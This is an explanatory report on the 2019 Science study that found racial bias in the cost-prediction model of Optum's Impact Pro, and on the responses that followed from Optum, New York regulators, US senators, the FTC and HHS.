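# What followed the 2019 finding of racial bias in Optum's health-care algorithm

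## What did the 2019 study find, and how was the algorithm traced to Optum?

Hospitals and insurers in the United States run care management programmes for patients with complex health needs. Patients in these programmes get extra attention from nurses, more primary care appointments and help coordinating treatment. Places are expensive, so hospitals and insurers rank patients using software that gives each one a risk score. In 2019 Optum was a leading seller of such software. It is the health-services subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, which also owns the insurer UnitedHealthcare. Optum's product, Impact Pro, contained a model that forecast each patient's costs for the following year.

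In October 2019 *Science* published *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, a study of that model by Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. The algorithm did not use race. The researchers traced the bias to its label, the outcome that developers train an algorithm to predict. The label was medical cost, and the American health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White ones. The paper named neither Optum nor Impact Pro, but both names were public by the following day.

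### How the hospital used the score

The researchers used records from one large academic hospital, which they also left unnamed. According to Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019), they were studying the effects of care management programmes when routine checks showed lower scores for Black patients than for equally sick White patients. They had the algorithm's inputs, scores and label, and could link them to what later happened to each patient, whereas outsiders who study a commercial algorithm usually see only its output.

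The sample included primary care patients enrolled between 2013 and 2015 in risk-based contracts, under which a hospital carries some of the financial risk of its patients' care. It contained 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, observed over about 100,000 patient-years. All were insured, 71% commercially and the rest through Medicare, the federal programme mainly for older people.

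Each year the algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from the year before (age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications, costs) to produce a score. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment in the programme. It referred those above the 55th to their primary care doctor, who received some background on the patient and considered whether the programme would help.

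### Accurate on cost, biased on health

At the 97th percentile of scores, the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26% more than the 3.8 among White patients with the same score. Yet the two groups' care cost nearly the same. In the top 5% of scores, care in the following year cost $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. At the median score, it cost $5,147 and $4,995, respectively.

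Statisticians call a score calibrated when people with the same score have the same average outcome, whatever their group. If R is the score and Y the outcome, the condition is E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White], where E is the average. The equation roughly holds at every level of the score when Y is next year's cost, but not when Y is the number of active chronic conditions.

Both results can be true because, as Obermeyer and colleagues found, Black patients generated $1,801 a year less in costs than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. If a hypothetical White patient with four conditions costs $10,000 a year, a Black patient with four conditions costs about $8,200, and a model that forecasts cost well will rank the Black patient lower. To reach the same score, the Black patient would also have to cost $10,000, which on average takes more illness. Even a perfect forecast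 of cost would reproduce this gap.

Costs have to be compared between Black and white patients who are equally sick, because Black patients in the sample had more chronic conditions (1.9 against 1.2) and so cost more overall ($8,442 a year against $7,540). *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), a conference abstract from that January, describes how a heavier burden of disease raises Black patients' costs while lower spending on any given illness reduces them. Mullainathan expressed some surprise at the result, reasoning in an interview with Chakradhar (2019), in *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased*, that if the health system serves Black patients badly, they should be sicker, and an algorithm that looks for sick people should flag them more often.

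The researchers also tested whether Black patients had lower costs because their illnesses were less expensive to treat. When they compared people with the same specific conditions, the gap shrank to $1,144, so the type of illness explained only part of it. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. To explain the gap, the researchers relied on earlier literature, which points to transport, inflexible jobs and child care, as well as mistrust and discrimination inside the clinic. They could not determine from their own data how much each contributes.

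A count of diagnoses also leaves out how severe each illness is, so the team examined laboratory results and vital signs. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse kidney function, more severe anaemia and higher cholesterol. Their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over several months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using an earlier long-term study, the researchers associated that difference with a 30% difference in mortality. This is perhaps the paper's firmest evidence, because a blood test depends much less than a diagnosis code on how a doctor fills in a record.

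### What a different label would change

The researchers simulated a programme without the health gap. They compared a White patient just above the cut-off with a Black patient just below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. At the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

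Those two percentages became the study's most quoted result. They are the Black share of the selected group, not the share of Black patients who would get help. The 46.5% figure came from a simulation rather than a working algorithm, although *Researchers Find Racial Bias in Hospital Algorithm* (Evans and Mathews, 2019) credited it to an alternative algorithm that the researchers had built. The simulation used patients' actual conditions, which are not available when a forecast is made. It also moved only Black patients into the group, while sicker White patients below the cut-off stayed out. The figure is better read as a measure of the gap at the cut-off than as a prediction of what a repaired product would do.

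The researchers built working alternatives, which had smaller effects. They trained three new models on the hospital's data in the same way, again without race, and changed only the label. They then looked at the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Black share of the highest-risk group | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
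|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The paper's term for this is label choice bias, which means that the predicted outcome differs from the one that matters, and differs more for some groups than for others. A developer could defend any of the three labels, and their predictions correlate highly, but the Black share of the top group nearly doubles between the first row and the last. Choosing patients on health is less useful to a buyer who mainly wants to find expensive patients, since the group chosen that way accounts for 12.1% of spending instead of 16.5%.

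Obermeyer and colleagues did not treat the choice to predict cost as foolish. Care management programmes exist partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. Powers was blunter, saying in *Study Highlights Racial Bias in Optum Risk-Prediction Algorithm* (2019) that the algorithm did "a great job" of predicting costs and that the problem lay with organisations that use cost as a proxy for need.

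Doctors had the final say over most enrolments, but their decisions barely corrected the bias in the scores at this hospital. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and the difference was not statistically significant in the paper's test (P = 0.83). It would have been 26.9% if the hospital had picked the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions from among those with similar scores.

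Other users relied less on the score. Vogeli's employer, the Boston hospital system Partners HealthCare, had mapped its high-scoring patients and found that many lived in the region's wealthier neighbourhoods. It decided to add its own clinical information, according to *Population health tools may exacerbate health disparities* (2019), and only about 15% of its candidates for care management were identified by a high score alone.

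### From "the algorithm manufacturer" to Impact Pro

In the Science paper, the company appears only as "the algorithm manufacturer", but readers had some clues to its identity. The researchers placed the algorithm among the ten that the Society of Actuaries had evaluated and described its maker as an industry leader in data and analytics. In the full title of their January abstract, they put the number of people affected at 70 million. Obermeyer repeated that number in a talk in the summer of 2019 and added that the developer was a subsidiary of an insurance company. Optum gave the same number for its own risk-prediction product.

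Reporters named the company on the day of publication, Thursday 24 October. Johnson (2019) identified the seller as Optum in a Washington Post story stamped 2:00 p.m. Eastern time. Evans and Mathews followed in the Wall Street Journal the same day, and credited the Post and "Science News" with reporting it earlier. "Science News" is probably the news department of Science itself, whose reporter Michael Price had interviewed Obermeyer. The first version of Nature's story did not name Optum, and its editors added the name on 26 October.

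Neither the Post nor the Journal named the product, Impact Pro. The earliest dated document that does is a 25 October letter to UnitedHealth Group's chief executive, David Wichmann, from Linda Lacewell, New York State's superintendent of financial services, and Howard Zucker, the state's health commissioner. Government Technology quoted a passage that names it.

PBS may have named Impact Pro a day before the letter did. Its undated article, *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients*, says the study was announced "today", which would date the article to 24 October. PBS gave no source for the name, so it remains unclear who linked the algorithm to Impact Pro.

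The published study identified neither the algorithm nor its developer, as Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* noted. Some later accounts still credit the researchers with identifying the algorithm as Optum's. According to the summary in MLex's *New York officials decry Optum healthcare allocation algorithm as biased* (2019), the Science article found fault with Impact Pro, and Government Technology describes the study as being about a product by that name.

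Optum's own statements, which grew more specific over about ten days, settle which algorithm was studied. The first, reproduced by Morse in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, mentions only "these tools". A later one refers to "the cost model". By 2 November, a spokesman had thanked the researchers for validating "the cost model within Impact Pro", in an email quoted in *Population health tools may exacerbate health disparities*. The spokesman added that Impact Pro has several features, including the cost forecast and one that looks for gaps in patients' care. The study therefore tested only one model within the product, and its results do not extend to the rest.

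The researchers did not explain in the paper why they left out Optum's name. According to their declaration of interests, no confidentiality agreement limited what they could report, they took no money from the manufacturer, and they had no contact with it until the analysis was complete. Optum then reproduced the result on its own national data. The researchers may have left the name out because they saw the problem as industry-wide. "This is not a problem with one algorithm, or one company," Obermeyer told Nature, and the researchers likewise wrote in the paper that the algorithm is typical of its industry. None of them, however, is on record as giving this as the reason.

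### How many people the algorithm covered

Press reports variously put the number of people the algorithm was applied to at 70 million, 100 million and 200 million. Obermeyer and colleagues, citing industry estimates, gave the largest figure as the number of Americans to whom all commercial risk-prediction tools of this kind, not just Optum's, are applied each year.

News coverage seems to have taken the figure of 100 million, which described a class of algorithms, and applied it to a single product. Mullainathan used it for "a category of algorithms" in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Healthcare prediction algorithm found be biased against blacks* and in the interview with Chakradhar, where Mullainathan mentioned that the category had several manufacturers. But the introduction to that interview gives 100 million as the reach of "the algorithm". KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals*,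 a round-up of the coverage, then attributed the number to Optum, and PBS attributed it to Impact Pro.

That leaves 70 million as the best supported figure for Optum's product alone, since the researchers' abstract and the company's description agree on it. It is still a rough figure, and the final paper replaced it with the phrase "millions of patients". The Journal's reporters counted customers instead and found more than 50 organisations on Optum's website. The patient totals all count people whose data went through the software, not the sick Black patients who missed a place in a care management programme. The study estimated that shortfall at a single hospital.

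## How did Optum respond, and did its work with the researchers reduce the bias?

Optum was the first to check for the gap beyond that one hospital, and it got the same result when it repeated the researchers' analysis on its own national data. It then worked with them on a version of the model with a different label, which cut the measured bias by 84%. In public, though, Optum called the researchers' conclusions misleading, and it later blamed the hospital for using the model incorrectly. There is no public evidence that Optum built the new label into Impact Pro.

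### The test on Optum's own data

The researchers approached Optum only after finishing their analysis. In a conference talk on 22 March, *Discrimination by Algorithm and People*, Mullainathan (2019) called the idea "a lark". The team expected the company to tell them they were mistaken, and reasoned that it could not stop them from publishing. Instead, Optum was "super responsive". The talk took place seven months before the paper came out, so Optum had known about the problem for at least that long when reporters called in October.

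Optum ran the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, which Mullainathan described as about 10% of its data. Obermeyer and colleagues reported that, by one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same risk scores. That is a total for the whole dataset, so it is not comparable with the hospital's averages per patient. The paper does not give the number of Black patients in Optum's dataset. If, for illustration, one in ten were Black, the excess would average about 0.13 conditions per Black patient across all levels of risk, and most of those patients were presumably fairly healthy. Optum's patients also differed from the hospital's because its test left out Medicare patients.

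The researchers then suggested changing the label and nothing else. The new model used the same patients, the same inputs (still without race) and the same training process. Instead of next year's cost, it predicted an index that combined a prediction of health with a prediction of cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions:

(48,772 − 7,758) ÷ 48,772 = 41,014 ÷ 48,772 ≈ 0.84

About 16% of the gap remained, perhaps because the index still included cost. The paper does not give the weights of the index's two parts. It also does not report how much worse the index was at finding expensive patients, which a hospital or insurer with its own money at risk would want to know before switching.

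There is also reason to be cautious about the 84% improvement. It was measured by counting chronic conditions, and the new label included a prediction of health, so a large improvement was roughly what one would expect. Blood tests would have been a harder check, as they were at the hospital, but the researchers reported no such results for the index. They also did not report how many more Black patients the index would have put above the cut-off for extra help.

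Later accounts described the test as more complete than it was. In Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms* (2021), Obermeyer recalled working with the company on a revised version that predicted several measures of health need instead of cost, and credited that version with the 84% reduction. According to the 2019 paper, the reduction came from the index, which still included cost. The next stage of the plan was a predictor of several dimensions of health, which the researchers hoped would be released "in a future round of algorithm development".

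The researchers worked unpaid and had no formal relationship with Optum, so they seem to have had no contract requiring the company to release anything.

In the talk, Mullainathan offered two explanations for why developers had chosen cost as the label. One was that hospitals and insurers care about money even where society cares about health. The other was misunderstanding, since health policy researchers often conflate health and spending without noticing, and everybody was new to these prediction tools. Optum's cooperation persuaded Mullainathan that misunderstanding was a big part of the explanation. In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, a New York Times column that December, Mullainathan (2019) repeated that the manufacturer had not intended a biased result.

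Optum's help with a test is weak evidence that it was willing to sell a model that is worse at finding expensive patients. Helping cost the company little, while selling such a model might cost it a good deal more. Only a release would have shown whether Optum was willing to do so.

### Optum's public defence

Optum gave the press a general statement and then a sharper one, and Morse reproduced both. In the first, Optum recommended supplementing its tools with information such as socio-economic data, and warned customers never to substitute the tools for a doctor's knowledge of the patient. In the second, it thanked the researchers for confirming that the model was "highly predictive of cost", then called both the hospital's use of the model and the researchers' conclusions "misleading". It argued that the cost model was one of many data elements for choosing patients, and that the doctor's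 expertise was the most important of them. Optum did not mention in either statement that it had reproduced the researchers' result.

In Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*, UnitedHealth Group also said that Impact Pro uses more than 600 clinical measures to find gaps in patients' care. It said doctors can then close those gaps, especially for people in underserved communities. But the company gave no figures to show that this made up for the bias in the score.

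Powers agreed that the model predicted cost well, but told Nierengarten (2019), in *Using Algorithms for Population Health Management*, that using such a model to direct help to the neediest would disadvantage Black patients and others whose costs are lower at a given level of health.

The disagreement was over who had made the mistake. Cynthia Burghard, an analyst at the market research firm IDC Health Insights, came close to Optum's view in *Population health tools may exacerbate health disparities*. The software listed people by cost, as designed, and in Burghard's view the bias entered when a hospital used that list to decide whom to help. Marshall Chin, a doctor and ethicist at the University of Chicago, also questioned whether the hospitals had chosen a measure that fitted their mission. Chin acknowledged that many run on small margins and are under pressure to save money.

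By July 2020 Optum had hardened its position. Its spokesman Tyler Mason wrote to Undark, an online science magazine, that the study "grossly mischaracterized" the algorithm based on "one health system's incorrect use of it". According to Massive Science's version of the article, *Is artificial intelligence worsening COVID-19's toll on Black Americans?*, the recommended use was to forecast patients' costs, not to help doctors make decisions about care. Mason added that the model caused no racial bias when customers used it this way.

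This is hard to reconcile with what the company had said nine months earlier. In October 2019 it described the cost model as one of the elements "intended to be used to select patients for clinical engagement programs". The hospital used the model to select patients for such a programme. Perhaps Optum meant that the hospital relied too heavily on the score, but Mason's phrase, "completely inconsistent with any recommended use", is a much stronger claim.

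Optum's marketing also weakens its case. On its product page, *Impact Pro for analyzing future health risk*, the company offers to help customers identify the people "who will benefit most from population health management programs", and it was already selling the product in those terms in 2019. A customer would have had little reason to think that choosing patients by risk score was a misuse, even if, as Optum could argue, the sentence describes the whole product and not the cost model alone.

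*How software infuses racism into U.S. health care* (Ross, 2020), an investigation for the health news site STAT, found that none of the makers of the most widely used systems warned users about the risk of racial disparities. Vogeli also complained to Ross about the lack of warnings.

Replying to Mason, Obermeyer wrote to Undark that everyone knew the model predicted cost and everyone "was very obviously using it to predict risk", including developers, hospitals, insurers and researchers. On this account, the hospital did make a mistake, but the whole field was making the same one, and Optum built and sold its product in a way that encouraged it.

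### Did doctors' judgement correct the scores?

Optum relied mainly on doctors as a safeguard, but doctors at the hospital in the study barely corrected the scores. Obermeyer and colleagues measured this by comparing the patients who enrolled, 1.3% of the sample, with groups they selected using four simulated rules. Each score band in the table is one percentile of the original risk score.

| Selection rule | Black share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
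|---|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| Random choice within each score band | 18.3% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Most predicted chronic conditions within each score band | 26.9% | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost, ignoring score bands | 17.2% | 10.0% | 4.7% |
| Most predicted chronic conditions, ignoring score bands | 29.2% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

Doctors who added nothing to the algorithm's score would, in effect, choose patients at random within each score band. The real doctors' choices raised the Black share of the patients chosen by 0.9 percentage points compared with random choice. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised it by 8.6 points. The doctors therefore made about a tenth of the correction available to them, and even that could be due to chance.

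The last column damages Optum's argument more. Enrolled patients had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions, almost the same share as the random group and about half the share that selection on predicted health would have captured. By this measure, the doctors were not finding sicker patients of any race.

The doctors may have had good reasons for their choices. Eligibility depended partly on where patients received primary care, whether they lived in a nursing home and whether their insurance was continuous, and the simulations leave out many of these factors. Doctors may also have preferred patients who seemed likely to take up the help, which a count of illnesses does not measure. The results come from one hospital's programme, and other hospitals may have run theirs better. Still, the results are the study's only direct evidence on whether a doctor's expertise makes up for a biased score.

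The same figures do support Optum's more general advice to supplement the score. Selecting patients by predicted health within score bands brings the Black share to 26.9%, close to the 29.2% from dropping the cost score altogether. A hospital could keep the cost model and remove most of the difference by adding a good measure of health. In the simulation, however, that measure was a second algorithm that the researchers had trained themselves.

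Partners HealthCare did something similar by hand. Besides patients with high Optum scores, it looked for people with several chronic conditions, missed appointments or frequent emergency visits, and it left the final choice to primary care doctors. It used the score as one element among many, much as Optum recommended, but only after checking the scores itself. In 2019 it stopped using Optum's algorithm for its care management programme. The replacement uses only information about patients' chronic conditions.

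### Did Optum change the product?

In the March 2019 talk, Mullainathan said that Optum had an adjusted algorithm "that they're going to start rolling out". This is the strongest statement on record that a release was coming. By October the researchers wrote more cautiously of a "goal". Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who was not involved in the study, praised the researchers in Scientific American for contacting the company, which could improve a system already in use.

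The later accounts are few, and none reports that Optum released a revised algorithm. In early November 2019 Obermeyer said that the team was in touch with Optum about possible versions, but Optum had not commented on whether it would adopt the researchers' changes. In a December column, Mullainathan credited the manufacturer with a prototype. Mason could have announced a repaired model in an email to Undark in July 2020, but in the passages that Undark published, Mason defended the original one. In October 2020 Ross still wrote in the present tense that Optum's product predicts costs. In 2021 Obermeyer again described the revised version and cited the 84% figure, but did not mention a release.

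In a November 2021 press release, UnitedHealth Group (2021) described a working group, co-led by an Optum medical executive, that reviews clinical algorithms for effects that could widen racial disparities. The company was announcing its support for removing race from a standard equation for kidney function. It did not mention Impact Pro, which had a different problem, since its cost model never used race.

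In February 2024, Obermeyer testified to the Senate Finance Committee that it was unclear whether the algorithm was still on the market, according to KFF Health News' *Senators Weigh Whether Health Care AI Needs a Leash*.

Optum has not renamed or withdrawn the product as a whole. One version of its Impact Pro page dates from 2024 or later, since it carries a notice about the cyberattack on Change Healthcare, another UnitedHealth business. On that page, Optum still says customers can "forecast expenditure costs and medical service needs". A product can forecast costs and also rank patients by something else, so this wording does not show which label the risk score now uses.

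## What did New York's regulators and Senators Booker and Wyden demand, and what came of it?

New York's regulators told UnitedHealth Group to show that Impact Pro did not discriminate or to stop using it. Less than six weeks later, Senators Cory Booker and Ron Wyden asked two federal agencies and five health companies what they were doing about biased algorithms. It is unclear how the New York inquiry ended or what answers the senators received. The best documented result is that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, cited the study in its advice to businesses in 2020 and 2021. The federal government has since both tightened and loosened its rules on discrimination in health care.

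### New York's letter

Linda Lacewell, head of New York's Department of Financial Services, and Howard Zucker, the state's health commissioner, wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive, David Wichmann, on 25 October 2019, the day after the study came out. Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims* describes the letter as the first step in an investigation.

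The regulators told Wichmann that UnitedHealth had to either show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using Impact Pro and any other analytics program with the same problem. They set a strict standard, asking for proof that the product did not "perpetuate racially disparate impacts", in a passage quoted by Government Technology. A rule or tool has a disparate impact when it affects a protected group worse than others without mentioning that group. The cost model fits that description, since it never used race.

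Lacewell and Zucker wrote that such results are unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not", as quoted in FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. They also claimed that no healthcare or insurance entity may "produce, rely on, or promote" an algorithm with a discriminatory effect, according to MLex. All three outlets quote the letter, but none names the statutes behind these claims.

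The regulators, Lacewell and Zucker, followed the study's reasoning about past costs but drew a harsher conclusion than the researchers had. They wrote that reliance on such tools "appears to effectively codify racial discrimination" as the policy of health providers and insurers.

UnitedHealth would have struggled with the first option because Optum's own test had already found the same gap, and even the experimental model with a new label had not removed all of it. The second option was weak because the hospitals and insurers that had bought the product could keep using it after UnitedHealth stopped.

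### Could New York enforce its demand?

The two departments had more power over the users of Impact Pro than over its seller. The Department of Financial Services supervises insurers and the Department of Health oversees hospitals, but Optum was selling software. The regulators' clearest authority over UnitedHealth was through its insurer, UnitedHealthcare. They could also have pressed the New York hospitals and insurers that bought the product.

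Accounts of the letter differ on whom the claimed prohibition covered. Becker's Hospital Review describes it as a rule for insurers, but the wording that MLex quotes also covers any "healthcare" entity, and the verb "produce" seems aimed at developers. The outcome of a legal challenge might have depended largely on whether a software business counts as a healthcare or insurance entity because its parent company owns an insurer.

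The legal standard was also open to dispute. Earlier in 2019 the Department of Financial Services had applied a disparate-impact standard to insurers that use outside data and algorithms to decide whom to insure and at what price. The law firm Carlton Fields objected in *NY DFS Delivers an Icy Blast to Insurers Using External Data Sources* that this standard "has no basis in insurance principles". It argued that under insurance law, a rate has traditionally been considered unfair when it does not reflect the underlying risk.

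Care management is not underwriting, but if the two standards applied to it, Impact Pro's risk score would meet the one based on cost and fail the one based on its effect on Black patients. Optum and the researchers disagreed along much the same lines, though not in legal terms.

The department later said it has the power to audit "an insurer's use" of artificial intelligence and outside consumer data, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NY regulators focus on potential for AI discrimination by insurers*. That power, too, applies to insurers that use a tool, not the companies that sell it, and nothing links the policy to the Optum case.

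In early December 2019, New York was still investigating, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Senators seek answers from CMS, private payers on potential racial bias*. UnitedHealth had responded publicly by defending the cost model as an accurate predictor of cost. It is unclear whether the company gave the regulators anything more, such as the results of Optum's own test. In 2024, Obermeyer did not know whether Optum still sold the original algorithm, which suggests that New York had not publicly forced it off the market. UnitedHealth settled a separate case with New York in 2021 over mental-health coverage.

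### The senators' questions

Booker and Wyden, both Democrats, sent their letters on Tuesday 3 December 2019. *Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*, from Wyden's office, lists the recipients. Two were heads of federal agencies, Joseph Simons of the FTC and Seema Verma of the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the two big public health insurance programmes. The others were executives at UnitedHealth Group, Humana, Cigna, Aetna and Blue Cross Blue Shield. Some reports name CVS Health instead of Aetna because CVS owned Aetna and the letter went to Karen Lynch, who held senior posts at both.

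The senators asked for answers by 31 December. Eddy, in *Senators urge health orgs to combat racial bias in AI algorithms*, counted six questions, some with many follow-ups. *U.S. Senators Target UnitedHealth, Humana, Aetna, Cigna, BCBSA with Algorithm Bias Inquiry* (Shulas, 2019) has the fullest list of the questions for the companies. The table adds details from Fierce Healthcare, Nextgov's *Senators Want to Know How FTC, CMS Will Prevent Bias* (2019) and The Verge's *There’s no quick fix to find racial bias in health care algorithms* (2019).

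| Recipient | What the senators wanted to know |
|---|---|
| CMS | Whether it requires health plans and hospitals to report on the algorithms they use; what it is doing about bias; whether its enforcement powers are adequate |
| FTC | Whether it is investigating harm to consumers from discriminatory algorithms; whether it will commit to doing so; whether its enforcement powers are adequate |
| The five companies | How many algorithms they use, for which decisions, and how many people are affected; whether diverse teams develop them; how often they audit for bias; whether they compare results before and after introducing an algorithm; whether any current algorithm disadvantages some patients |

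The senators also asked each company to commit to halting any biased algorithm immediately "where possible", until it had eliminated the bias. If a company could not easily halt one, they asked it to commit to paying to investigate and fix it. These requests came closest to New York's demand but were considerably weaker. Booker and Wyden were in the Senate minority and could not compel anyone to answer.

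The senators wrote to Cigna's chief executive, David Cordani, that the technology "holds great promise" for improving the health of populations, provided that companies recognize the risk of bias. Shulas reports that they also acknowledged to the FTC that UnitedHealth was trying to fix the problem.

A company could have answered the questions about audits truthfully and still missed the kind of bias the study had found. Brian Powers, who co-wrote the study, told The Verge that an automated bias detector would not have caught it, because the algorithm did what its developers had trained it to do. An auditor who checked only the cost forecasts would have found little wrong. The senators' question about which decisions the algorithms were making was more useful, because it could prompt a company to compare those decisions with what the algorithms predicted.

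There was also no agreed way to carry out an audit. Nicol Turner-Lee of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, described the existing practices to The Verge as "more like best efforts".

The press covered the letters before the answers were due. In his opening statement at a 2024 hearing on the same subject, Wyden mentioned no replies. Obermeyer was the one who brought up the letters at that hearing, and he credited them with "a great impact" on the insurers.

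### What the FTC did

The FTC published guidance for businesses on artificial intelligence on 8 April 2020, about four months after the senators wrote. Its opening paragraph uses the study as the main example of how an algorithm adopted with good intentions can produce unfair results. The FTC cites the case again later when it recommends outside testing, because independent observers had discovered the problem.

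The guidance describes how the FTC examines a tool for illegal discrimination. The FTC looks at the inputs, including stand-ins for race such as census tracts, but it reviews the outcomes regardless of the inputs. If a protected group fares worse, the agency considers the company's justification, and then whether a less discriminatory alternative would achieve the same results.

Under this test, leaving out race would not have been a sufficient defence for Impact Pro. Optum could have justified the product by its accuracy in predicting costs, and the dispute would then have been over whether the alternative label was good enough at finding expensive patients. However, the FTC illustrated the test with lending, where the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination. It did not explain how the test would apply to a hospital's choice of patients for extra care.

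Obermeyer presented the study at the FTC's annual privacy conference that July. In the transcript, FTC's *PrivacyCon 2020* (2020), Obermeyer calls the case a market failure. Neither the developers nor their customers had noticed the bias, though many of the customers were committed to reducing disparities. Obermeyer wanted regulators to start by defining bias for each use of an algorithm. For a score that decides who gets help with their health, patients with the same score should have the same health needs. An outsider can test this by comparing scores with patients' later health, without seeing the developer's code or trade secrets.

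Obermeyer told the FTC's Ben Rossen that guidance from regulators would be "incredibly valuable" because no software developer wanted to release a biased algorithm, but developers had no agreed way to check for bias. His view of the industry is generous, because its customers also pay for cost forecasts.

On 19 April 2021, the FTC published a second piece of guidance, more directly relevant to a company like Optum. The FTC stated that the ban on unfair or deceptive practices in its founding law covers "the sale or use" of racially biased algorithms. The ban therefore applies to vendors, which were the weak point in New York's position, and is not limited to credit. An unfair practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. A patient whom a hospital passes over because of a score would have trouble avoiding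 the harm, because patients generally do not know that the score exists.

The agency also warned companies that what they tell business customers about an algorithm must be truthful and backed by evidence. It mentioned Obermeyer's talk but wrongly said the Science paper came out after the conference. It advised companies to test algorithms before use and periodically afterwards. If they did not hold themselves accountable, it added, "the FTC may do it for you".

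The study clearly influenced this guidance, since the FTC describes it in both documents. The senators' letters may have influenced it too, but that is a guess from the order of events. Neither document mentions Booker or Wyden, and the FTC had been working on the subject for years, with a report on big data in 2016 and a hearing on algorithms in 2018. The agency also did not name Optum or announce the investigation that the senators had requested. Both documents are advice on how the FTC reads existing law, published on its business blog, and they created no new legal duty.

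### Medicare and the federal discrimination rules

At the February 2024 Senate hearing, two expert witnesses urged the government to make hospitals vet AI tools as a condition of taking part in Medicare, which implies that CMS did not already require it. One of them, Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, testified that most health-care organisations still had no robust process for reviewing such tools.

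By then, CMS had acted on a different use of algorithms. Medicare Advantage plans, the private insurance plans within Medicare, may use algorithms to help decide whether treatment is medically necessary, but they must also consider each patient's circumstances and have a medical professional review the decision. CMS clarified this rule the week of the hearing, according to Mello's testimony in the hearing's printed record, the Senate Finance Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026). The rule addresses refusals of treatment, not the ranking of patients for extra help, and Mello did not connect it with the Optum study.

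Another federal rule is much closer to the facts of the study. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed new regulations under Section 1557 in *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2022). The final version, published in May 2024, includes a provision, § 92.210, on discrimination in the use of "patient care decision support tools".

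According to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, the term covers software and even paper flowcharts, and it includes tools that assess a patient's health or determine eligibility for certain care. A risk score that a hospital uses to choose patients for a care management programme seems to fit. The provision applies to the organisation using the tool, so a hospital could not simply blame its supplier. California had also approached users when it sent its 2022 inquiry to hospitals. The study came before both actions, but how much it influenced them is unclear.

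A federal court struck down the 2024 rule's provisions on gender identity in October 2025. HHS (2026) confirmed in a June notice that the other provisions remain in force, which should include § 92.210 as it applies to race.

In July 2026, however, HHS (2026) ended disparate-impact liability under its regulations for another law, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Title VI prohibits racial discrimination in federally funded programmes, and the regulations had covered discriminatory effects as well as intent. HHS removed the provisions on effects immediately, without first asking for public comment, as LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) explains. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026), a brief by a health policy research organisation, discusses the potential consequences for racial and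 ethnic disparities.

The change matters for cases like Impact Pro, where there was no evidence of a discriminatory purpose and a Title VI complaint would have had to rely on discriminatory effect. Its implications for § 92.210, which rests on a different statute, are less clear, and it does not alter New York's own laws.

### Wyden's hearing and the Algorithmic Accountability Act

Wyden chaired the Finance Committee hearing on 8 February 2024 and used the Optum case to argue for legislation. In the opening statement, Wyden named the company and summarised the study's finding. Wyden said "Nobody is watching" when describing how such a system had come into general use. The prepared text, *Wyden Statement at Finance Committee Hearing on AI in Health Care* (Wyden, 2024), adds that HHS did not "yet" oversee the use of these systems. The final version of § 92.210 came out three months later.

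Wyden's complaint that biased tools "bypass important doctor expertise" fits this case poorly, because doctors at the hospital in the study had barely corrected the algorithm's scores. A law that only guaranteed a doctor's involvement would have changed little there.

Wyden also put forward a figure of 100 million affected patients, which should be treated with caution. Obermeyer had estimated that decisions about some 150 million patients a year involved cost-predicting algorithms in 2019. Wyden reduced this to 100 million to allow for the one algorithm that the researchers had helped to correct, and asked Obermeyer whether that many patients were now suffering discrimination. Obermeyer replied only that such algorithms were still in use, but Wyden then presented the 100 million to colleagues as Obermeyer's judgement. The figure counts everyone whom the software scores, including the White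 patients who benefit from the bias, as did the totals in the 2019 press coverage.

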